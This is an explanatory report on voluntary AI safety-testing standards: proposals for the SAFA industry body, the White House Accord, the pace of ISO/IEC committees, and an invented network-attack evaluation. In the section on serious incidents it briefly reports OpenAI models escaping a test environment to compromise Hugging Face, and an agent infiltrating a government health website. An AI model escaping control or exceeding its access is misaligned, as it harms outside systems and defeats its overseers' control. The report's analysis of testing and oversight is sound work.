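# Voluntary standards bodies for AI safety testing: how fast they work, who controls them, and whether they arrive before the incidents

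## What is a voluntary standards body, and what would an AI safety testing standard contain?

A technical standard is a published document that sets out, for repeated use, how people should make, measure or manage something, such as the thread of a screw or the layout of a bank card. Companies, governments and committees of experts now also write standards for artificial intelligence. Part of that work covers safety evaluations, which test whether a model can, for instance, break into a computer network or help a novice make a chemical weapon. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, run many of these evaluations on their own products using their own methods. Paskov, Cohn and Hernández-Orallo find no generally established protocol for evaluating AI, so two laboratories can test the same model for the same danger and reach opposite conclusions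 in good faith. A shared standard would remove much of their freedom to choose their own methods, so it matters who writes it, how long they take, and whether they finish before something goes wrong.

A voluntary standard is a published specification that no law obliges anyone to follow. In international trade law, all standards are voluntary. The World Trade Organization defines a standard as a document, approved by a recognised body, that contains rules or characteristics "with which compliance is not mandatory" (reproduced in ANSI's *Standards Alliance Handbook*, 2022). If compliance is mandatory, the document is called a technical regulation. This report keeps the word "voluntary" because everyday usage also applies "standard" to legal requirements, such as the federal "safety standards" that American carmakers must meet.

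A standards body is an organisation that writes and maintains standards. Definitions differ on how much agreement a standard needs. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, the IEC, define a standard as a document established by consensus, and *Concepts, terms, definitions*, from Croatia's standards institute (HZN), repeats that wording. Under ISO/IEC procedures, consensus requires resolving substantial objections. ISO (1976) went further and required the consensus or general approval of "all interests affected", a test that three companies agreeing among themselves would not meet. ISO's *International standards and "private standards"* (2010) grants that private documents may be perfectly valid for their purpose, but points out that the people who write them do not work under the disciplines that bind a formal committee. Some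 of those disciplines are set out in the WTO's voluntary code of practice for standards bodies. A body that accepts the code publishes its work programme at least every six months and gives interested parties in other member countries 60 days to comment on a draft, as the International Trade Administration explains.

### Four kinds of body

Formal standards committees work through national standards institutes. ISO and the IEC share a committee for information technology, JTC 1, and its subcommittee SC 42 writes their AI standards. Under the rule described in ISO/IEC (1994), a JTC 1 draft became an international standard only if at least 75% of the national bodies voting approved it. The European equivalent is JTC 21, which the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Its experts apply through their national institutes, and *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* (Smith)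 reports that there are hundreds of them, from 35 countries. The European Commission has asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. All ten concern "high-risk" AI systems, which are those for sensitive uses such as hiring. The Commission relies on a separate code of practice for general-purpose models, so JTC 21 would not have produced a test of whether a frontier model can hack even if it had finished on time.

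Companies join industry consortia directly, without countries as members, and can publish as soon as the members agree. MLCommons, whose members come from industry and universities, maintains shared benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items that anyone can use to compare systems. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded another consortium, the Frontier Model Forum, to work on safety and industry standards for the most capable models (李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*).

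Governments also organise this work without making law. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does this through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government has since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CAISI released a draft of voluntary testing practices, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments for 60 days. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of public AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is a guide for third-party evaluators, the organisations outside a developer that run or check safety evaluations.

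A self-regulatory organisation is a body that an industry runs or funds and that, unlike a consortium, enforces its rules on its members. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one for AI, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), modelled on the American regulator of brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). That regulator answers to a federal agency, but the three companies intend to start without government oversight, according to people familiar with the plan cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

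### Rules for the company and rules for the model

Trade lawyers distinguish rules about a product's characteristics from rules about how it is made (Jean Monnet Program, 2025). Much of the confusion about AI standards comes from overlooking this distinction.

A management-system standard prescribes how an organisation runs its processes. The best-known one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. A company that follows it adopts policies, assigns responsibility for risks, keeps records and audits itself. It could do all of this and still release a model that hacks into banks, because the standard doesn't set any results that the model itself must achieve. The European Commission says the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the quality management that the EU's AI Act requires. It has ordered a replacement, which will also be a standard for how providers run their processes.

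A performance standard prescribes a test and the result a product must reach in it. Only this type of standard specifies what a developer's model must pass. Car crash tests are a familiar example, and América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* contrasts them with AI testing. Government engineers drive cars with dummies inside into walls, measure what happens to the dummies, publish the data and set national rules for vehicles.

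Many AI tests exist, but few set a passing score. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, worked with CAISI to build DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the company ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67%. A performance standard would add the score at which a developer must hold a model back or strengthen its safeguards. NIST takes the opposite approach in another draft, NIST AI 200-2, which offers organisations a method for building their own evaluations instead of "one-size-fits-all tests", in the words of ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

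There are good reasons for that caution. A pass mark goes out of date as quickly as the models it was set for, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns evaluators about "saturated" tests, on which the leading models all score too high to be told apart. A requirement to keep a risk register doesn't have this problem, but it also doesn't stop a company from releasing a model.

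### A worked example: can the model break into a network?

Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and an evaluator wants to know whether it can carry out a network attack. The evaluator builds a sealed imitation of a company's computer network, with the kinds of weaknesses real networks have and a target file on the best-protected machine. The model receives a command line and an instruction to steal the file, and if it succeeds, that is evidence that it could be dangerous.

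The American government has a test for this kind of ability, or at least a framework for one. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported its completion in August. The White House has not published it, so the example below is invented. It shows the settings that a standard has to specify before two evaluators can get comparable results.

| What the standard must fix | An invented entry |
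|---|---|
| Tasks | Ten simulated networks, in three grades of difficulty, which no developer has seen |
| Number of attempts | Fifty per network, each on a fresh copy |
| Tools and prompting | Command line and common attack software; eight hours per attempt; evaluator may improve the prompts beforehand and logs every change |
| Safeguards | One full round with them on, one with them off |
| Threshold | Any theft of the target file on a network of the hardest grade |
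| Who runs the test | A third-party evaluator whose fee does not depend on the result |
| Who sees the result | The regulator in full; the public in summary, before release |

The choice of tasks determines which skill a test measures. Exploiting one forgotten password takes a different skill from crossing a defended network unnoticed, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to define the skill precisely before they run anything. Keeping the tasks secret matters because developers train on whatever is public, and a model that has been trained on the questions will score too high. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks are any good.

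The number of attempts can decide the result of a test. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of stealing the file in each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance in a single attempt. That gives 5% for one attempt, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. If the model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It takes a hundred failures in a row to lower that upper limit to 3%. NIST has published a statistical method for calculating margins of error for test scores, NIST AI 800-3, and illustrated it with results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks.

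A threshold has to be read together with the number of attempts. Under the rule "any success in ten attempts", the model above crosses the threshold 40% of the time. Under "success in more than half of ten attempts", it does so about three times in a million. The first rule is stricter, and it is more realistic when an attacker can simply try again. Crossing the threshold also needs to have a consequence, such as a delay or a report.

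How much of a model's ability a test reveals depends on the tools and prompts used. Evaluators call drawing out that ability elicitation, and poor elicitation makes a capable model look harmless. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to score every model by the same criteria but to let prompts differ between models when the aim is to find the upper limit of an ability. Its guide does not cover tests of agents, meaning models that use tools over many steps, though it says many of its practices carry over. Testing whether a model can carry out a network attack falls into this category. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives CAISI related findings on how reliably agents perform.

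Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitors that a developer puts around a model. Testing with safeguards on measures what an ordinary customer could get the model to do, while testing with them off measures what someone could get it to do after stealing it or bypassing the protections. Both figures are useful, but a standard that doesn't specify which to report lets a developer publish the lower one. An evaluator can't infer one figure from the other. FedScoop reports that in the DualChem trials, models often recognised a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway.

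A testing standard would also specify who runs the tests and who sees the results. A developer that tests its own model knows it best, but also has the most to lose from a bad result. AI testing is much less open than car crash testing, where results are published. When the White House announced its hacking framework on 3 August, it didn't disclose the document, the metrics or the date on which companies would begin to use it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The text was still secret when CBS News later reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In August, members of Congress also began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems, América TeVé reports.

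### How a voluntary standard gains force

Purchasing is the most direct way to make a voluntary standard binding. A ministry or a bank writes the standard into its contracts, and a supplier that wants the business has to comply. NIST counts buyers among the readers of its draft and expects evaluation results to inform procurement. Insurers can similarly refuse cover, or charge more for it, until the developer has passed a given test. The Box Commons told CAISI in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that evaluation results increasingly inform underwriting, but one commenter's assertion is weak evidence of how many insurers do this.

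When someone injured by an AI system sues its developer for negligence, the court asks whether the developer took reasonable care. A published standard is evidence of what a careful company would have done, so a developer that ignored it would need to explain why. Following the standard helps the developer's defense but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed, because a court may find that the whole industry was careless.

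Legislators can also refer to a standard in law. In the European Union, the European Commission requests harmonised standards, the standards organisations draft them, and the Commission reviews them against the law. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that complies with it enjoys a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must assume that the provider meets the legal requirement the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. A provider may still choose another way to comply, but it must then show that its approach meets the requirement. Australia's government, by contrast, announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate mandatory protections through its Australian AI Standards, including independent evaluation of frontier models, with a new regulator and "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security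 Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has named no thresholds and no starting date.

### Capture, conflict of interest and serious incidents

A voluntary standard can end up in a contract, a judgment or a statute, so the people who write it hold some public power even if nobody gave it to them. A person has a conflict of interest when they have to judge a question and also have a stake in the answer. An engineer who helps set the threshold that her employer's next model must stay below has one, however scrupulous she is. Capture occurs when a rule-making body is actually steered away from the public interest and towards the interest of those it is meant to constrain. It can produce a lax threshold, or a test so expensive that only the largest companies can afford it. Conflicts of interest are easy to document, but capture is much harder to show because one has to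 know what the rule would have been without them.

A serious incident is one in which a model actually harms people or systems outside the developer, or gains unauthorised access to them. The reported compromise of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, by OpenAI models that had escaped their test environment counts, as does the infiltration of an Australian government health website by an OpenAI agent. A model that escapes its controls but affects only the developer's own machines does not count. American agencies would still want a response to it, since the voluntary practices described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* address any agent that acts without instruction to undermine its operator's controls. Outsiders can often confirm an incident that meets the narrower definition without the developer's help. However, that definition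 leaves out near misses, which the Australian review of the health-website case wanted developers to be able to report under legal protection.

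## What are the leading AI developers setting up, and by when?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to open SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of 4 December 2026, neither the companies nor a major news organisation had confirmed a launch. The three have also signed the Accord with the White House, alongside Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The signatories have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. SAFA would write common rules for several companies, whereas under the Accord each company writes its own.

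### Hassabis's proposal

The idea for SAFA came from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, who ran Google's AI work until August 2026. On 14 July, he called on the United States to set up a standards body for frontier models in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

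A month earlier, the Trump administration had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch its next model only to government-vetted partners. Developers' interest in a fixed testing procedure is partly commercial, because it would spare them such surprises. Hassabis gave Axios a safety reason for moving quickly, which was that within 18 months, open-source models that no government controls could have dangerous cyber capabilities and pose graver biological and nuclear threats. He wanted the new body running "before year-end".

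Under his proposal, the body would choose benchmarks and set thresholds on them. A model that met the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer gave it away. All other models would be exempt. Developers would voluntarily hand over Frontier-class models before release. Testers would measure the models' abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, and look for deception or attempts to bypass safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help where national security was at stake. The body would update its tests, perhaps every quarter, and drop any that had become too easy. Once the procedure had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass it before deployment in the United States. Hassabis also allowed for the body to coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

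The voluntary stage is looser than some of the coverage suggested. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) described a review at least 30 days before release, but Hassabis wrote "up to 30 days", which a developer could satisfy by handing over the model the day before. The invented network test in the previous section totals 1,000 attempts of up to eight hours each. Evaluators with 30 days could finish it by running a dozen copies of the model at once. With three days, they would need more than a hundred copies and would have little time to improve the prompts or investigate a worrying result.

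Hassabis wanted most of the money to come from industry. He argued that the body would have to attract first-rate technical staff and pay for enough computing power to test models on a large scale. Those needs justify a large budget, whether it comes from industry or Congress. Kahn adds that the White House would probably like a scheme that costs taxpayers nothing. Hassabis told Axios that, to counterbalance the industry money, he envisaged a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In his essay, he wrote only that the board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. The body would also consult the developers on the first tests, until it had enough expertise to write its own and keep them secret.

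Many industry leaders welcomed the idea, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft (Peers, *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a stronger body. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) likens his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration, because it would create a government agency able to block a model's release from the start. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary tests, but said in Kahn's article that the scheme needed "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones, along with independent audits. Hassabis had not said who would decide whether the voluntary procedure had worked, or by what date.

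### How a federal plan became a private one

For a few days the proposal looked likely to become government policy. On 17 July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). The SEC would have supervised the new body. According to Kahn, the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them.

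The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled, and accounts of the reason differ. 李, summarising The Information's reporting, says it stalled because Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's, publicly opposed it. Stan (2026), summarising the same reporting in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says the draft won too little support inside the administration. Both could be true, since the executives' opposition may have turned officials against the order. Both accounts rest on anonymous sources. 李 adds that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further. The companies had wanted a federal supervisor but went ahead without one.

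Zuckerberg objects to any common body, public or private. Meta argues that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). CNN's Hadas Gold (2026) noted in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg reportedly gave President Trump the same advice in private. The argument for this position is serious, since the company that built a model would be blamed for its failures. But Meta competes with the three founders, so it has a commercial reason to resist thresholds they would help set. The head of the Canadian developer Cohere made a similar complaint when he accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel".

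Huang's best-known remarks are about predictions of catastrophe. At a conference in Los Angeles on 14 September, he called such predictions "alarming and troubling" and "irresponsible", and said the idea that AI could destroy humanity "is not grounded on science", The Straits Times reported. He was disputing the case for urgency, and didn't explain there what he thinks is wrong with a testing body, which could be useful against ordinary hacking even if every prediction of extinction were mistaken. Nvidia sells the chips on which developers train their models, so it would lose business if a standards body slowed the industry down.

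By then the three companies were already talking. Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for slower development, and Hassabis responded by pointing to his July proposal. CNN reported the talks two days later, and OpenAI confirmed them on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information reported the planned body's tentative name and target date.

### What SAFA would do, and what its founders had not decided

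李 lists four tasks for SAFA under the reported plan. It would support third-party testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and spell out how to carry out the safety promises that the companies had already made separately. It would also set up a system for certifying that independent auditors are qualified to check developers' work.

The working group had not agreed on whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI, the government's testing unit, already does some of this work, but some members thought it lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted to supplement its tests. ETV Bharat reports similar doubts in the industry about CAISI's expertise and funding. CAISI has also had trouble keeping its leaders. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, Kahn writes. The reported plan includes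 no rule for which result would count if SAFA and CAISI tested the same model and reached different conclusions.

Membership was also undecided. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, but its planners did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round. Those developers could join later if their models reached the thresholds. At the start, the rules might apply only to the companies that had asked for them, and a developer that rejected the idea could continue as before.

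Enforcement is the largest gap. As Stan points out, the reports don't describe what powers SAFA would have over a company that broke its rules. A developer whose model breaks into another company's network has strong reasons to keep quiet, so an incident-reporting rule with no penalty for silence relies on the developer to act against its own interest.

The candidates the group had discussed for the leading posts included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who directed President Biden's science office; and Condoleezza Rice, the former Secretary of State. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, while 李 says only that they had not yet contacted some of the people on the list. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. He would bring experience from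 both sides, but also ties to a company that SAFA is supposed to judge and to the agency with which it might have to divide the work.

SAFA had no confirmed launch in October or November. It wasn't late by its founders' own target, which runs into early 2027, but Hassabis had hoped for a working body "before year-end", which was less than a month away. He has become chair of Google DeepMind and plans to spend more time on policy. On 4 December he was at Buckingham Palace to support AI principles launched by King Charles, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Those principles aren't designed to shape regulation either.

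Meanwhile, SAFA's founders were pursuing other plans. Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill that would require the largest developers to test their models and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that outside evaluators would have to register with the department and report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours. To stop a model, the government would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. If the bill passed, the department's list of registered evaluators might not match SAFA's list of certified auditors.

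OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, a declaration by six governments and ten companies. The companies promised to develop common technical standards and to allow some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google had not signed and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

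### How SAFA compares with FINRA

FINRA is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses individual professionals and is funded by its members' fees (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). Much of its power comes from federal law. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, a firm that buys and sells securities for the American public generally has to join. FINRA must file rule changes with the SEC, which can reject them, and members can appeal FINRA's penalties to the SEC.

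| Feature | FINRA | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokerage firms | Voluntary; criteria undecided |
| Approval of rules | The SEC reviews them | No government supervisor |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None set out |
| Funding | Fees from its members | Not settled; Hassabis proposed mostly industry money |
| Licensing | Individual securities professionals | Would certify outside auditors |

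SAFA would therefore start without the first three features, which depend on one another. FINRA's fines work because a broker that refuses to pay can lose its membership, which it needs to stay in the business. SAFA's founders could sign a contract allowing it to fine them, but a company that disliked a decision could leave and keep selling its models. Hassabis's original plan addressed this in its second stage, when American law would require frontier models to pass the tests, a requirement that a private body cannot create by itself.

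SAFA could copy FINRA's funding more easily than its other features, but even the funding would differ. FINRA collects fees from thousands of firms and can afford to lose any one of them. If three companies funded SAFA equally, losing one would remove a third of its income, so each would have considerable influence over the budget without having to make any threats.

FINRA's critics think it is too gentle, even though it has legal powers and a federal supervisor. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them now and then than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it applied the label to none, although the consultancy SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG advises lawyers in securities disputes and used only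 public information, so its count isn't neutral or complete.

### The Accord and its deadlines

While SAFA was still a plan, the White House obtained a different set of promises. On 29 September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord, a one-page document. With it, the United States kept to self-regulation for the major developers, in the reading of Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes its four layers of control:

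1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This covers cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the same things from outside.
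4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives both sets of reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks and listed companies have long used similar arrangements, but the Accord has no penalties and no federal agency supervises it. According to Mondaq, it also doesn't specify what an auditor must test, who qualifies as independent or whether anyone outside the company may read the report. The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and they acknowledged in the text that legislators might eventually turn its steps into law.

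A government task force follows up the Accord. It adopted its charter in mid-October, as Semafor's Ashley Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. On 3 December its members met the companies, and they agreed on official deadlines for four of the Accord's central goals, according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A Reuters dispatch on CNA gives the details from the White House's statement:

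| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; aim to have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Each company sets its own standards under the Accord. Suppose that one developer requires a person to review every attempt by a model to leave its test environment, while another requires a monthly summary of such attempts. Both could have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January and receive a clean audit. The audits would show whether each company followed its own rules, but not which model was safer. The Accord is therefore closer to a management-system standard than to a performance standard.

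The Accord leaves each company responsible for its own products, as Zuckerberg had argued it should, which may explain how Meta could sign it while rejecting a common standards body. One advantage is that the Accord covers two companies that are outside the SAFA group and whose chief executives had resisted new rules. Mondaq also argues that a requirement for effective, independently tested controls may stay useful longer than detailed technical instructions.

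The companies' deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for their minimum standards, so an auditor may take the job before anyone has settled what it will audit against. SAFA's plan to certify auditors could help with the missing rules on qualifications. But if SAFA opens in early 2027, the signatories that keep to the timetable will already have chosen their auditors.

### What the Frontier Model Forum has done since 2023

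Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have belonged to a body with a similar purpose, the Frontier Model Forum, since it was founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum's publications on testing are mostly guidance. In 2024 it released *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, which gives general advice on designing and interpreting tests, and later that year a classification of the evaluations that developers run before release. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published in 2025, describes how a developer can judge whether a model has abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

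These documents give companies a shared vocabulary, which helps when two laboratories mean different things by the same test. None of them sets the tasks, the number of attempts and the threshold together, as a common performance standard would have to, and none binds the Forum's members. In 2025 the members made a firmer commitment by signing an agreement to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement doesn't oblige a company to run a particular test or to hold back a model that does badly.

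An anonymous person who worked with the Forum doubts that another organisation will solve the problem. In the reporting that 李 summarises, this person said that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies to answer public concern about risks. The speaker may have private reasons for saying so, but the Forum's record gives the remark some support. However, the Forum was never responsible for enforcing rules, while SAFA plans to issue certificates, which it could withhold. An auditor without a certificate could lose clients if developers had already agreed to hire only certified auditors.

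## How long does a testing standard take, and why do committees run late?

On the normal schedule, an ISO/IEC committee takes about three years to turn an accepted proposal into an international standard, and the rules allow more than four. Most of that time goes to drafting, answering comments and reaching agreement, and only a small part to voting. Economists have studied why committees agree slowly when their members have money at stake, but mostly for standards that make products work together. Those standards differ in important ways from tests of whether a product is dangerous.

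### From proposal to publication

ISO/IEC (2026) sets out the stages in its Directives, the common rulebook for its committees. JTC 1, the parent of the AI subcommittee SC 42, also has its own procedures, published in ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (2023), so details can differ for AI standards. National standards institutes cast the votes, and those that have committed to active work in a committee are its participating members.

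| Stage | What happens | Official time |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | The committee explores a subject that isn't ready for a standard | 24 months at most |
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start | 12-week vote, or 8 weeks if the chair shortens it |
| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a draft | No separate limit |
| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft | 8 to 16 weeks per round; rounds can repeat |
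| Enquiry | National bodies vote and send comments | 12-week vote, then up to 16 weeks to prepare the final text |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text | Up to 12 weeks to circulate it, then a 6-week vote |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | 6 weeks |

ISO's planning chart counts time from when members approve the proposal. The committee must reach the enquiry stage by month 30 and the approval stage by month 36. If it misses either date, the central office automatically cancels the project, although the committee can ask for one extension of up to 12 months. *Opplæringstrinn II*, training material from Norway's standards institute, Standard Norge, gives a default of 24 months to the enquiry draft and another 12 to publication. It lists the shortest route as nine months, for a project that goes straight from the proposal to an enquiry draft.

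The 36-month limit applies to the approval stage, so publication can come later. A project that reached that stage on the last permitted day, and then used all the time allowed for circulating, voting and publishing, would be published about three and a half years after the 36 months began, or four and a half with the extension. Both are still shorter than the average development time in 1991, which was 87 months according to an IEC annual report cited in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009). By 1999 the IEC claimed to finish a fifth of its standards in under three years.

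After the 36-month period begins, a project with one round of comments spends 26 weeks, or a sixth of that period, waiting for replies and votes: eight weeks for the comments, 12 for the enquiry vote and six for the final vote. Halving all three waits would save only three months.

ISO/IEC's 36-month limit excludes time spent on interlaboratory testing, in which several laboratories run the same test and compare their results. A committee can ask to put the project on hold during this testing. Anyone writing a test for dangerous abilities should want this check, so a careful committee could take much longer than 36 months without officially being late.

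### What a negative vote costs

An enquiry draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments don't count. The limit on negative votes can be the harder condition to meet. If 24 participating members vote and nobody else does, seven votes against defeat the draft, even though the other 17 (71%) support it.

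If a draft is voted down, the committee's quickest option is to revise it and hold another vote, which takes eight weeks plus the time needed for the revision. If the disagreement goes deeper, the text returns to the committee stage for another round of comments, which takes at least eight weeks. The secretariat then has up to four weeks to compile the comments and, once members agree, up to 16 weeks to submit a finished draft. With a new 12-week vote, this process can take 40 weeks, or most of the permitted extension, even if one round of comments is enough.

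ISO/IEC allows no technical changes to the final draft once voting has begun, so a committee can't prevent a defeat with a late compromise. If the draft is voted down, the committee can send it back to any earlier draft stage, cancel the project, or publish the text as a Technical Specification, which ISO/IEC uses when a subject is still developing. A committee can also choose this form from the start. It then needs only a working draft and an eight-week vote with a two-thirds majority, although it can add a round of comments.

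SC 42 published its overview of how to test AI systems as a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2. The final stretch alone, from draft to publication, took more than five months. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) dates the draft to 26 May 2025, the start of the publication stage to 5 August, and publication to 2 November. SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), a notice from a certification company, calls the document the "first milestone" in a series on AI testing.

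The specification explains how to apply an existing family of software-testing standards to AI. According to its scope, an organisation chooses suitable tests based on the risks of its system (ISO/IEC, 2025). An evaluator planning the network-attack test described earlier could use this guidance to justify and document its methods, but the scope does not specify a number of attempts or a threshold.

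Consortia can move faster. MLCommons took its safety benchmark, AILuminate, from version 0.5 to version 1.0 within 2024. Part of its advantage comes from starting the count at version 0.5, which was already an early release of the test. That interval is more like SC 42's path from draft to publication than its full path from proposal to publication. A consortium also doesn't need the approval of national bodies, so quick publication isn't in itself evidence of wide agreement.

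### How far AI moves in the meantime

One way to describe AI progress is by the length of task a model can complete, measured in the time a skilled person would need for it. If this length doubles every four months, roughly in line with recent estimates, it grows by a factor of 512 (nine doublings) while a committee spends 36 months on a standard, and by a factor of 4 (two doublings) if the standard takes eight months.

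| Time to publish | Doubling every 4 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 36 months | 512 | 64 | 8 |
| 48 months | 4,096 | 256 | 16 |

If the best models could complete one-hour tasks when the committee began, and that length doubled every four months, they could complete four-hour tasks after eight months. By the time the committee finished, they could complete 512-hour tasks, or about 13 weeks of full-time work.

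This calculation is an illustration rather than a forecast, because current test suites contain too few very long tasks to measure the longest horizons reliably, and the pace may not hold for three years. A model that can complete tasks 512 times as long is also not necessarily 512 times as dangerous. Still, even at the slowest rate in the table, task length grows by a factor of 8 over 36 months, which is enough to make many of the original tasks too easy.

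Some parts of a test go out of date more slowly than this. In the hypothetical network test, the simulated networks and the threshold would soon need replacing, but the rules on how many attempts to make, how to log changes to prompts and whether to switch safeguards off could last for years. A slow committee can therefore write useful rules for running a test, even if its tasks and threshold are out of date by the time they are published.

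### Committees, markets and holding out

*Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) is the classic economic comparison of two ways firms can settle on a shared technology when each prefers a different one. In a committee, firms negotiate before anyone makes an irrevocable choice. In a market, they don't talk, and they coordinate successfully if one firm commits first and the others follow. If two firms commit to different technologies at the same moment, they end up incompatible.

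In their model, a committee is slower than letting each firm commit to a standard on its own, but it is more likely to produce a common standard, and it does better overall even after allowing for the value of speed. Combining the two works better still. Firms keep negotiating, but any of them can break off and commit to a standard, which gives the rest a reason to settle.

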